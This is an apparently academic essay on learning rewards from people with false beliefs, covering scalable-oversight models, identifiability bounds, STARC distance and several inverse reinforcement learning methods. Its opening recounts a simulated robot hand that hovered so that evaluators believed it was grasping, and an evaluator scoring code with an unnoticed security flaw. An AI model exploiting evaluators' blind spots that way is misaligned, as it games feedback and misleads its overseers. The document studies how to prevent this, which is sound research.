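In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out what a learner could infer if it knew what an evaluator believed. They mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to be holding the ball when it was only hovering in front, so people gave positive feedback. A learner that knew people believed the hand was holding the ball could credit their feedback to grasping, which they wanted, instead of to hovering.

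In their model, an evaluator cares about certain features of a behaviour. Feature i has a value r_i, the behaviour really has an amount f_i of it, and the evaluator believes that it has an amount b_i. The evaluator's score and the behaviour's true worth are then

score = Σ b_i r_i

worth = Σ f_i r_i

The difference between them is Σ (b_i − f_i) r_i. Like the belief-error term, it multiplies each error in belief, b_i − f_i, by r_i, the value of what the belief is about.

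In one example, an evaluator scores computer code and overlooks a security flaw. In a simplified version, working code is worth 3 and a security flaw is worth −4. The evaluator gives 3 both to a sound program and to a working program with a flaw they haven't noticed. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw the flaw infers that flaws don't matter to them. A learner that knows they missed it can't tell how much flaws matter to them, because neither score depends on that. A reward that favours security flaws would fit the scores equally well.

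Now suppose the evaluator also scores a program in which they do notice a flaw, and gives it −1. The learner with the correct model of their beliefs correctly calculates the value of a flaw as −1 − 3 = −4. The learner that assumes they noticed both flaws has two contradictory scores for the same kind of program. The value that best fits both scores is −2, half the true penalty.

Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the worth of every possible behaviour even if the evaluator is wrong about some things, as long as each behaviour's real features can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the evaluator believed they saw. This requires the evaluator to sometimes believe that each relevant feature is present. Prior knowledge about the evaluator's values can make up for missing examples. In a case about children's stories with four features, the learner needs three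 stories instead of four if it starts with the information that the child dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as they like scary stories.

The vacuum cleaner's owner is right about what happened but wrong about what else could have happened. The model can represent this mistake with a feature such as "missed a room it could have cleaned", which the owner believes is present when it isn't. A learner that models this false belief can attribute the low rating to the supposed negligence. To infer how much the owner minds a stuck robot, it also needs a rating of a run in which the owner realises that the robot is stuck.

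The main difficulty is that the learner needs the evaluator's beliefs about each behaviour. The theory also assumes that evaluators give exact scores and that their values add up across features. Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model could supply the beliefs, for example if prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it.

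## How far the inferred reward can be from the true one

Some of the beliefs described so far were far from accurate, such as the 90% confidence of a player whose crossing usually fails. Nobody can model a person's beliefs perfectly, so it matters whether a small error in belief leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

For the player beside the lava, the error in the inferred reward depends on the real chance of success as well as on how wrong the player's belief is. A learner that fits only the value of the goal multiplies the true value by the ratio of the believed chance of success to the real one. Suppose the true value is 3. If the real chance is 40% and the player believes it is 41%, the learner infers 3.075. If the real chance is 1% and the player believes it is 2%, the belief is again off by one percentage point, but the learner infers 6.

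More generally, the belief-error term can't exceed the product of the discount, the probability that the demonstrator misplaces, and the gap in value between the best and worst states. With rewards between −1 and 1, that gap is at most 2/(1 − γ), or 20 at a discount of 0.9. A demonstrator who misplaces 5 percentage points of probability can therefore shift the inferred reward of an action by at most 0.9. At a discount of 0.98, the limit for the same error is 4.9.

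But this limit applies to only one of the many rewards that would explain the behaviour, and only if the learner can give every action its own reward. Two groups of researchers have looked for broader guarantees and reached almost opposite conclusions.

### A tiny difference in behaviour, a huge error in reward

Hong and colleagues first asked how far the inferred reward can be from the true one if the demonstrator behaves almost as the learner's model predicts. They then asked how much a false belief changes behaviour. They measured the gap between predicted and actual behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

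Their first theorem is negative. Take any decision problem with continuous actions, any model of the demonstrator, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance ε, however small. There is then a demonstrator who meets three conditions:

- Every recorded action is the demonstrator's most likely action under the true reward.
- The demonstrator's behaviour is within ε of the model in every state and for every possible reward.
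- The squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

In one example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ). A person with θ near 0 prefers low numbers, and one with θ near 1 prefers high numbers. The learner assumes the person is noisily rational, but a person with θ below 0.001 is actually a billion times more likely than that model predicts to pick a number from one extremely narrow interval. If that interval is near 1 and the learner sees a single choice from it, the learner infers a θ close to 1, when the true value is close to 0.

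If the interval is 10^−12 wide, the person picks from it about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence from the model is only about 0.01. The recorded choice is the most likely one only in the sense that it has the highest probability density. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a record may not be representative and that they built the demonstrator's bias around the actions in the data.

This demonstrator's behaviour also changes abruptly when θ crosses 0.001, which a fixed false belief about dynamics couldn't cause. Under the soft Bellman equations, behaviour changes gradually as the reward does, whatever dynamics the person believes in. So the theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary errors in the learner's model, but it doesn't show that small false beliefs are dangerous.

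### When better models guarantee better rewards

The positive theorem needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some constant c. It can then have only one peak, so an action that has started to lose favour as the parameter rises can't regain it. If this holds for both the demonstrator's real policy π* and the learner's model π̃, then

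E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E KL(π* ‖ π̃).

Here θ* is the true parameter and θ̃ is the inferred one. The left side is an average over possible datasets. The right side is an average over the states the demonstrator visits, with both policies evaluated at the true reward.

A learner with unlimited data picks the parameter that makes the data most likely. Because the log-likelihood curve bends at least as much as c requires, the likelihood falls off quickly on either side of its peak. The true parameter fits the data worse than the peak does, but by no more than the divergence between the model and the real behaviour, which limits how far it can be from the peak. This version of the argument needs log-concavity only for the learner's model.

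The lava game satisfies that condition. At the true goal value of 3, the learner predicts that the player will cross 55% of the time, but the player actually crosses 85% of the time, which gives a divergence of 0.20. If the goal could be worth anything from 1 to 7, then c is 0.019, and the inferred value can be off by at most 4.5. The actual error was 3.75. The constant c shrinks with the square of the real chance of success, so the guarantee gets weaker as the crossing gets more dangerous, which is also when the learner most overestimates the goal's value.

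Log-concavity can fail in simple problems. In Hong and colleagues' counterexample, a person stands in the middle of a 3-by-3 grid, and going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. If the alternative is worth 6, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6. A noisily rational person then goes up 88% of the time when θ is 2, 27% when it is 5, and 88% when it is 8. A learner that sees only this choice can't distinguish 2 from 8.

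Log-concavity can fail whenever an action leads to further choices. In a single choice between options whose values are linear in θ, the logarithm of each option's probability always bends downwards as θ varies. But the value of an action that leads to another choice is roughly the value of the better option there, which bends upwards. Planning several steps ahead is the reason for using inverse reinforcement learning, so log-concavity needs to be checked in each application. Hong and colleagues argue that it is natural for many policies, and the errors in their simulations and their study with human pilots behaved as the theorem predicts. They also warn that someone who relies on the bound where log-concavity fails could infer a badly wrong reward without knowing it.

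### From a false belief to a change in behaviour

The remaining step is to bound the change in behaviour by the error in belief. Let Δ_P be the largest total difference between believed and true probabilities for any state and action. It counts overestimates and underestimates separately, so 5 misplaced percentage points give a Δ_P of 0.1. With |A| actions and rewards no larger than R_max in either direction, Hong and colleagues prove that

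E KL(π* ‖ π̃) ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)².

With 4 actions, an R_max of 1 and a Δ_P of 0.1, the bound is 80 at a discount of 0.9 and 2,000 at 0.98. Both are too large to rule anything out, because a noisily rational model with those rewards gives every action at least some small probability. That alone keeps the divergence below about 21 at a discount of 0.9 and 101 at 0.98, even if the demonstrator's beliefs are completely wrong. At a discount of 0.9, the bound rules anything out only when Δ_P is below about 0.026.

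The guarantee also improves slowly as the error in belief shrinks, because the two results together bound the *squared* error in the reward by a multiple of Δ_P. Cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth requires cutting the error in belief to a hundredth. The belief-error term shrinks in proportion to the error in belief, so these bounds are probably much too loose for small errors. They are mainly useful for showing that, if the assumptions hold, the inferred reward approaches the true one as the learner's model of the demonstrator's beliefs improves.

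### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, whose results are much more pessimistic, object to measuring errors by the distance between parameters. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes the parameters enormously, but the person still ranks every policy in the same order. Reversing all of someone's preferences changes the parameters very little if those preferences are very weak.

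Skalse and Abate instead use a distance called STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison". To calculate it for two rewards:

1. Take all the rewards that differ from the first only by potential shaping or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average, and choose the smallest of them. Do the same for the second reward.
2. Divide each result by its length, so that the overall scale no longer matters.
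3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that makes every policy equally good is at a distance of 0.5 from any other kind. (Skalse and Abate also give roughly 0.5 for two unrelated rewards, meaning rewards at right angles to each other, but by their formula it is 0.71.)

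The STARC distance limits regret, the value someone loses when a robot optimises the wrong reward. The largest possible regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of this distance. A large distance therefore always means that some change of policy would look like an improvement under the inferred reward but do real harm under the true one.

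The two measures behave very differently in the drawbridge example. The bridge is up 10% of the time, and the learner fits only the value of waiting, whose true value is −4.

| Chance the driver thinks the bridge is up | Inferred value of waiting | Error in that value | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −8 | 4 | 0 |
| 30% | −12 | 8 | 1 |
| 50% | −20 | 16 | 1 |

The driver makes only one choice, so the inferred reward ranks the two roads either correctly or in reverse. At a believed chance of 20%, the learner doubles the penalty for waiting, but the bridge remains the better road and the STARC distance is 0. Somewhere above 27%, the ranking flips and the distance rises to 1.

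STARC measures distance under one set of dynamics. If the city started raising the bridge 20% of the time, the reward in the second row would favour the ring road, while the driver's true reward would still favour the bridge. A distance of 0 under the current dynamics therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot can safely use the reward under different ones.

### No guarantee, however small the error

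Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started with a stricter test than STARC. To pass, a learner must infer a reward with exactly the same best policies as the true one. They prove that a learner is never certain to pass if it assumes different dynamics from those the demonstrator plans with, whichever dynamics we use to judge the result. This holds for any model of behaviour that is unaffected by shifting reward between next states while keeping the average the same, which includes optimal and noisily rational behaviour.

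That left open whether an almost correct belief would lead to an almost correct reward. Skalse and Abate thought it probably would, but in their next paper they proved that an almost correct belief does not guarantee this.

A learner's model is called ε-robust to a kind of demonstrator if three things hold. Any reward with which the model reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour must be within ε of the true reward. Any two rewards that produce the same behaviour under the model must be within ε of each other. And the model must be able to reproduce any behaviour that the demonstrator could show. By the theorem, which covers the same models of behaviour as before, if the learner's dynamics and the demonstrator's differ at all, the learner's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds when the distance between rewards is measured by STARC under any dynamics and any discount.

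The threshold of 0.5 is the error a learner would make by always answering that the demonstrator has no preferences, when the demonstrator does have some. If we judge rewards by the true dynamics, no learner can guarantee a smaller error when the demonstrator's beliefs are even slightly wrong.

The proof relies on rewards that have no effect on the demonstrator's behaviour but matter under the true dynamics. Suppose a driver at the junction believes the bridge is up 11% of the time, when it is actually up 10% of the time. Let the driver's reward be +11 for getting straight home over the bridge, −89 for ending up in the queue, and 0 for everything else.

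The driver believes the bridge is worth 0.89 × 11 − 0.11 × 89 = 0 on average, the same as the ring road. Its true average value is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 89 = 1. If we reverse the signs of the rewards 11 and −89, the driver still values the bridge at 0, but its true value is −1. The driver chooses at random in both cases, so the learner sees the same behavior. However, the two reward functions rank the roads in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1. Any reward function the learner infers must therefore be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

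A learner that knew the driver's belief exactly would be in the same position, because the behaviour doesn't show which reward is the true one. A better model of the driver's beliefs therefore wouldn't solve this part of the problem, which doesn't come from misreading a belief as a preference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a problem of transfer. They prove that when a learner infers a reward under one set of dynamics and a robot uses it under another, the policies that are best for the inferred reward may be wrong even if the learner's model of behaviour is perfect. For any behaviour, the rewards that fit it include some whose STARC distance under the new dynamics is as close to 1 as we like. Inferring a reward from someone with a false belief always involves this kind of transfer, from the dynamics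 they believe in to the real ones.

### How worrying the counterexamples are

The driver in the example is unusual because the two outcomes have to differ by 100 points to shift the real value of the bridge by 1, and the driver's belief has to balance them exactly. If the driver's belief were 10.1% instead of 11%, the outcomes would have to differ by 1,000 points for the same shift. STARC doesn't show how large this difference has to be because it divides out the scale.

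If a driver also has ordinary preferences, the learner would have to account for a hidden reward of this kind in addition to them. If the hidden reward differs by at most 20 points between the two outcomes, it can shift the real value of the bridge by at most 0.2. For the driver in the earlier sections, the bridge is really 0.64 better than the ring road, so the hidden reward couldn't change which road is better.

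When a belief is more wrong, the inferred reward can be far from the true one without such extreme numbers. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which a person believes that each move may go straight or veer diagonally to either side, with all three directions equally likely, when in fact moves always go straight. One reward might give 1 point for any move to the right, straight or diagonal. Another might give −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. The person would expect an average of 1 point for trying to go right under either reward, so both lead to the same behaviour. But because moves always go straight, going right actually earns 1 point under the first reward and loses 1 under the second. These rewards are modest in size, but few people would value straight and diagonal moves so differently.

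Skalse and Abate note that the theorem might no longer apply if the learner could rule out such rewards in advance, but that finding the right restriction isn't straightforward, because the allowed set has to include the person's true reward. Forbidding rewards that depend on the next state is not enough. Potential shaping that has no effect under the believed dynamics can still have one under the true dynamics, and it can be written as a reward on states and actions alone. But if the learner knows everything about the reward except one number, such as the value of the goal beyond the lava, there is usually no way to add such shaping.

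Another of their theorems covers small differences in behaviour from any cause, and applies to every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the noisily rational one. If the demonstrator's behaviour may differ from such a model at all, a learner using it can't guarantee a STARC distance below 1, because some people barely care which option they take. A noisily rational person takes the bridge 50.25% of the time if they give it an advantage of 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if they give it a disadvantage of 0.01. A slight deviation from the model could make the learner confuse these two cases, although the rankings are opposite. Requiring the reward to have some minimum size doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward bigger without making the person care more.

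### Why the two groups disagree

Much of the disagreement also comes from the people who barely care. Hong and colleagues' measure treats their rewards as almost identical, since 0.01 and −0.01 differ by only 0.02, while Skalse and Abate's measure, STARC, treats them as being as far apart as possible. Which measure is better depends on how the inferred reward will be used. A robot that confuses the two rewards takes the wrong road, but the person loses only 0.01. STARC counts this as a maximal error because it compares the loss with the total at stake for that person, which was also tiny.

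The groups also ask for different kinds of guarantee. Hong and colleagues average over datasets and over the states that the demonstrator visits, and they measure the gap in behaviour only at the true reward. Skalse and Abate require the guarantee to hold for every possible reward, so a single unusual reward for which it fails is enough to break it. But a false belief about a state that the demonstrator rarely visits adds almost nothing to an average, even if a robot will later spend all its time there.

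The third difference is that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour best, which excludes hidden rewards. They call this assumption strong, and justify it by saying that ambiguity is a separate issue from errors in the model. Skalse and Abate reply that the assumption fails in most real cases, and also criticise Hong and colleagues for not settling whether log-concavity normally holds.

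Hong and colleagues' result is therefore useful for improving a model of human behaviour in a well-defined task, where the learner has only a few unknown weights and the data determine them. A more accurate model should then produce a more accurate reward. Skalse and Abate's result matters when someone wants to give an inferred reward to a powerful optimiser and be sure of the outcome. Behaviour alone can't guarantee that outcome, even if the demonstrator's beliefs are almost right.

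The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues measured errors in parameters partly because they couldn't bound a robot's performance in an unknown environment. They point out that in some environments, small differences between rewards lead to large losses.

Neither group calculates the typical error for realistic people and beliefs. Skalse and Abate sketch how to extend their framework to rewards drawn from a known distribution, which would give very strange drivers little weight. The resulting estimate would be closer to what a developer needs to know, but it requires a credible distribution of human preferences.

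### An expert from a different world

How badly a robot performs is a more direct measure of the damage. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* uses this measure for an expert and a learner whose environments have different dynamics. They share a reward that depends only on the state. The learner doesn't know the expert's dynamics and uses a form of maximum-entropy IRL that matches how often the expert visits each state.

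The paper compares this learner with one that had an expert from its own environment. The difference in the true reward they collect is at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where d measures the mismatch between the two environments in the same way that Δ_P measures an error in belief. With an R_max of 1 and a d of 0.1, the bound is 9 at a discount of 0.9. The best and worst conceivable policies differ by 20, so the bound excludes more than half of the possible loss. At a discount of 0.98, it is 245 and the largest conceivable loss is 100, so it excludes nothing.

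In an example with three states, one action leads to a good state worth 1 per step for ever, and the other leads to a bad state worth −1 per step for ever. The expert always chooses the good action, but in its world that action leads to the bad state 10% of the time. In the learner's world, the good action never fails, so to match how often the expert reaches each state, the learner has to choose the bad action 10% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.9, it collects 7.2 points on average instead of the 9 it would get by always choosing the good action.

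The loss grows in proportion to the mismatch, as it does in the bound. The paper calls the bound tight based on this example, but the loss here is 1.8, only a tenth of the bound of 18.

The paper's remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent who takes control some of the time and makes the worst available move. If the opponent is in control 10% of the time in the three-state example, its moves account for all the expert's visits to the bad state, so the learner no longer needs to choose the bad action itself and loses nothing.

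The general guarantee for the robust method is looser than the one for the standard method, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. The researchers tested it on five kinds of grid, including one whose reward wasn't a weighted sum of features. They varied the mismatch by sending the expert to a random square on up to 20% of moves and the learner on up to 10%. The standard learner's performance fell as the mismatch grew. The robust learner often performed nearly as well as a policy computed from the true reward, though it did slightly worse than the standard learner in some cases where the expert's moves were reliable. It also outperformed the standard learner on a grid with continuous positions and moves.

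These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the main comparison uses the best of four settings for the opponent's strength. A user who doesn't know the expert's dynamics would have to guess the setting. In the experiments, the learner's performance declined about as much as the standard method's when the opponent was too weak. An opponent that was too strong reduced performance slightly.

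An expert in a different world gets the results they expect, but a person with false beliefs about this world may not. In the corridor with two buttons, an expert whose buttons really are reversed presses left to move the robot right to cell 5. A learner that matches the cells visited also sends its robot to cell 5, using its own normal buttons, so it makes no mistake even though the buttons work in opposite ways in the two worlds. A demonstrator who only thinks the buttons are reversed also presses left, but this sends the robot to cell 1, and the learner sends its robot there too.

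The two cases look alike when a mistaken person avoids the part of the world they are wrong about. The walker who fears the ledge behaves almost the same as an expert from a world where one crossing in ten ends in a fall, since both nearly always take the detour. The imaginary opponent is unlikely to help the learner here, because it can only make moves that exist in the learner's world, where the ledge is solid rock and no move leads to a fall. The learner therefore still has to attribute the detour to the reward.

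## What it takes to remove the distortion

A driver who takes the drawbridge on 31% of trips may believe that it is up half the time, or may know that it is up one time in ten and dislike bridges. Let p be the chance the driver believes in and b the strength of the dislike. With the same penalties for driving and waiting as before, every pair of values that satisfies

b + 3.6p = 1.8

leads to the same 31%. (The 3.6 is the discount times the penalty for waiting.) A belief of 50% requires no dislike, a belief of 10% requires a dislike of 1.44, and a driver who thought the bridge was never up would need a dislike of 1.8. Observing more commutes doesn't help the learner choose between them.

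Behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from rewards, because both affect it only through the values of actions, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. As *Supervised Reward Inference* recounts, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour doesn't in general determine both a person's reward and how they plan, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Every remedy therefore needs a further assumption. Reddy and colleagues assume that the reward is known in some tasks and that the person's beliefs are the same in others. *Supervised Reward Inference* also uses known rewards, and assumes that people will keep behaving the same way. Herman and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the demonstrator's beliefs were correct. Gong and Zhang rely on prior distributions over rewards and beliefs, and Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian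 Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rely on a prior that favours accurate beliefs.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Suppose the learner knows that the driver doesn't dislike bridges, so b = 0. It can then infer from the 31% that the driver's belief is 50%. On the airport run, the driver takes the bridge about 1% of the time, and the learner doesn't know how bad a wait is. It infers the correct penalty of 12 by using the belief from the commute, whereas it would infer 60 if it used the true odds.

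Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, does this for larger problems. It estimates one set of believed dynamics T for all the training tasks, and separate action values Q_i for each task i. The objective is to make the observed actions as likely as possible, on the condition that each Q_i could come from someone who planned with T to maximise the known reward R_i. The soft Bellman error measures how far the values are from meeting that condition:

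δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − Σ T(s'|s,a) [ R_i(s,a,s') + γ V_i(s') ]

Without the condition, the algorithm could fit the actions by choosing suitable values for Q_i, and would learn nothing about T. Instead of enforcing it exactly, the researchers add a penalty for violating it and minimise

− Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s,a)²

The first sum runs over the observed actions, and the second over all states and actions in all tasks. The constant ρ sets the weight of the penalty. When there are infinitely many states, the algorithm checks the condition at a random sample of them.

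One training task is usually not enough to identify what the demonstrator believes. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor wants the robot in cell 5 and presses left in cell 2. The algorithm could conclude that they expect the left button to send the robot straight to cell 5. If they also press left in cell 2 when the goal is cell 4, the same reasoning implies that they expect the button to send the robot straight to cell 4. The button can't do both, but a belief that it moves the robot one cell to the right would explain both presses.

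The number of tasks required depends on how many beliefs the algorithm allows. On Reddy and colleagues' grid of 49 squares and four buttons, an unrestricted belief has 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free numbers. A complete record of behaviour on one task supplies at most 49 × 3 = 147, so even all 49 possible targets would supply too few. The estimates did improve as the researchers added tasks, but they also tried restricting the beliefs with an "action intent" prior:

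T(s'|s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a_int) f(a_int|s,a)

Here f is the probability that someone who chooses action a intends the real effect of action a_int. This leaves 588 free parameters, which four tasks could in principle determine. The prior suits people who confuse buttons, because each outcome they expect is one that some button really produces. In the simulations, the prior helped when the confusion was the same on every square, but its effects were mixed when the confusion varied between squares.

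But the prior can't represent the driver's belief, because neither road really leads to the queue more than 10% of the time. It can't represent the walker's fear either, because no real action leads from the ledge to a fall.

Treating rewards as known can also cause the opposite error. Suppose a second driver knows the true odds but really dislikes the bridge by 1.44. If the researchers assume this driver cares only about time, the algorithm will misread the dislike as a belief that the bridge is up half the time. On the airport run it will then infer a waiting penalty of 5.6 instead of 12.

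The method also needs beliefs that are fixed and fairly simple. For continuous problems, Reddy and colleagues described the dynamics with at most seven numbers, and they say that using more would require a better way to restrict the estimate.

### Learning rewards without modelling beliefs

*Supervised Reward Inference* uses tasks with known rewards to train two neural networks. One summarises a set of demonstrations, and the other predicts the reward of any state from that summary. Training reduces the squared error of those predictions. The method never estimates what the demonstrator believes. With enough data and under standard assumptions, its predictions become as good as the demonstrations allow. The method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test, which uses flawed demonstrators, and also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks.

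For the driver, the training data might pair bridge use of 31% with a waiting penalty of 4, and bridge use of 1% with a penalty of 12. A learner trained on many such pairs could infer the penalty on other trips without any information about the driver's beliefs about drawbridges. But if the driver found out the true odds, bridge use on the commute would rise to 65%, and the learner would infer a penalty of 0.8 instead of 4. The method works only if the driver chooses routes the same way in use as in training, and correcting the belief changes how the driver chooses.

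### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Often nobody knows the reward in any task. SERD, short for "simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics", is Herman and colleagues' method for estimating everything from the demonstrations. It maximises

Σ log π(a|s) + Σ log P(s'|s,a)

where the policy π depends on the reward and the believed dynamics, while P is the estimate of the true dynamics. In each round, the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equations for its current guess. It then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the likelihood of the data, and adjusts the parameters to increase it.

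Changing the believed dynamics P_H directly changes an action's value by γ Σ (change in P_H) V_H, which has the same form as the belief-error term. A flexible enough reward can cancel that change exactly. So if beliefs and true dynamics have separate parameters, every pair (b, p) that satisfies b + 3.6p = 1.8 has the same likelihood, and which pair the algorithm returns depends on where it starts.

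Herman and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by assuming that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics. They simulated someone crossing a landscape from a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. The believed and true dynamics shared the same 45 parameters, so every observed move gave information about both. SERD estimated rewards and dynamics better than methods that estimated the dynamics first, especially from few demonstrations, and its estimates also worked better on a second image. This is good evidence that SERD helps a learner that doesn't know the dynamics, but the experiments didn't test it on a demonstrator with false beliefs.

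GeReL, Gong and Zhang's method for ratings, uses priors to choose among the possible explanations. The prior for the reward weights is a bell curve. For each state and action, a Dirichlet distribution describes which sets of next-state probabilities the rater might believe in. The exact posterior is too complicated to calculate, so GeReL uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution q to it by maximising

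E[ log p(ratings, weights, beliefs) − log q(weights, beliefs) ]

The average is over weights and beliefs drawn from q. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw samples of reward weights and beliefs from q.
2. For each sample, work out how a person with those weights and beliefs would expect the robot to act, and what ratings they would give.
3. Move q towards samples that predict the real ratings well and are plausible under the priors.

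Random sampling makes the steps erratic, so the algorithm also subtracts a term that averages zero but cancels some of the noise.

Priors can strongly affect what the learner infers. The table shows what a learner with unlimited data on the driver's commute would conclude if it used bell curves as priors for the driver's dislike and belief. The prior for the dislike is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for the belief is centred on the true 10%.

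| Standard deviation of the prior for the belief | Inferred belief | Inferred dislike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 15% | 1.27 |
| 30 percentage points | 32% | 0.66 |
| 50 percentage points | 41% | 0.34 |

The correct answer is a belief of 50% and no dislike. GeReL's q also treats weights and beliefs as independent, so it can't represent the conclusion that the driver has either a false belief or a dislike. As a result, GeReL may give a confident answer that the data don't justify.

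### A prior for accurate beliefs

Wei and colleagues use a prior with one adjustable number, λ, that represents how accurate they think the demonstrator's beliefs are. Their method maximises the average of

log π(a|s) + λ log P_H(s'|s,a)

over the data. The second term rewards beliefs that would have predicted what really happened. A workshop paper by Wei, Zeng and colleagues, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Bayesian Theory of Mind*, presents the same approach as a form of "Bayesian theory of mind".

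The main result is that a high λ makes the learned policy robust. When the estimated beliefs are accurate along the demonstrator's usual paths, the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions depends on roughly

(reward the demonstrator really collected) − (value of the best plan under the estimated beliefs)

The method can increase this difference by making the estimated beliefs more pessimistic, which lowers the second part. On familiar paths, a high λ keeps the beliefs close to the data. Elsewhere nothing constrains them, so they move towards the worst case. The robot plans with these beliefs and therefore avoids unfamiliar situations. Robust planning does the same by design, planning for the worst dynamics consistent with the data.

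On a 5-by-5 grid, 43% of the inferred reward's weight was on the true goal square at λ = 0.5, compared with 21% at λ = 0.001. At the lower value, the estimated beliefs also included many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. Reddy and colleagues had warned of similar estimates when there is only one training task. On simulated walking robots, Wei and colleagues' two algorithms beat earlier methods in six of nine settings.

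This approach works for experts who know their environment, but it can restore the distortion when a demonstrator is wrong. If the reward is flexible enough to explain the driver's choices equally well under any belief, the first term is the same for every belief. With any λ above zero, the learner then selects the true 10% and infers the full dislike of 1.44.

Restricting the reward helps only a little. Suppose the learner can adjust only the penalty for waiting and also observes the driver at the level crossing, where the driver's belief is correct. For every positive λ, the learner still infers a penalty between about 10 and 12, although the true penalty is 4.

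The method might infer the walker's pessimistic beliefs about the ledge correctly, but only because the data contain no crossings of it. The robot plans with those inferred beliefs, so it avoids the ledge too.

Wei and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the robot can do than the demonstrator, and the limit is tighter when the estimated beliefs are closer to the true dynamics. A perfect estimate of a mistaken demonstrator's beliefs would therefore loosen the limit. They leave finding suitable priors for biased people to future work.

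### Changing the goal

A real preference should stay the same when the demonstrator's goal changes, while the belief-error term changes with the value of the outcomes. A driver who dislikes the bridge by 1.44 and one who wrongly believes it is up half the time behave identically on the commute but differently on other trips. The last column shows how many trips a learner would need, on average, to favour the false-belief explanation by 100 to 1 when it is correct.

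| Trip | Bridge use with a real dislike | Bridge use with a false belief | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 31% | 31% | No number is enough |
| Airport run | 18% | 1% | About 30 |
| Free afternoon | 48% | 94% | About 9 |

The free afternoon, when the driver enjoys watching ships, is the most informative because the false belief and the dislike then have opposite effects.

The test works only if the learner knows the waiting penalty for each trip. If it also had to infer that penalty, it could explain the airport run with a dislike of 1.44 and a waiting penalty of 44.

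### Changing the environment

The learner can also keep the goal and change the layout or the dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner first observes the demonstrator in each available environment. It then repeatedly chooses the environment expected to reveal the most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward that matter for planning.

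After the first phase, the loss from using the inferred reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments are available. In tests with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that went through the mazes one by one did after 100.

The main guarantee assumes the demonstrator plans with the correct dynamics in every environment. A second guarantee allows an imperfect demonstrator, if one reward close to the true one explains their behaviour in all environments. This covers people who are slightly wrong about the objective, or whose choices are more random than the learner assumes. The learner's loss then includes an extra amount, proportional to the demonstrator's own loss, that more demonstrations can't remove.

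The paper doesn't analyse false beliefs about dynamics, but the belief-error term shows when they break this assumption. Let P_i be the true dynamics in environment i, H_i the believed dynamics and V_i the demonstrator's values there. A single reward r̃ explains everything only if, for every i,

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ (H_i − P_i) V_i + Φ_i(s) − γ Σ P_i Φ_i

for some shaping function Φ_i. The error in every environment must therefore look like the same change in reward, apart from shaping. Three drivers who visit several cities show what can happen:

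- The first driver adds 40 percentage points to every drawbridge's real chance of being up. The belief-error term is −1.44 in every city, so a constant dislike of drawbridges explains all the behaviour.
- The second driver assumes that every drawbridge is up half the time and takes each one on 31% of trips. A reward with no penalty for waiting and a dislike of 1.8 explains this perfectly, but it is far from the true reward.
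- The third driver knows that one city's bridge is never up and that another's is up half the time, but is wrong about the bridge at home. The first bridge rules out a dislike of bridges. The second implies a waiting penalty of 4, while the one at home implies 20. No single reward fits all three.

The learner can tell that something is wrong only from the third driver's behaviour. The first driver's error is the hardest to detect because it looks exactly like a preference that holds across environments. Testing more environments therefore helps only if the demonstrator's errors differ between them, and if there are enough environments that the learner cannot adjust the reward to fit the behaviour in all of them.

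The guarantee also requires the nearby reward to be very close to the true one. With the settings in the paper's experiments, where the true reward is a vector with norm at most 1, the nearby reward must be within about 0.000005 of it. The learner may tolerate much larger errors in practice, but the proof covers hardly any false belief that noticeably changes behaviour.

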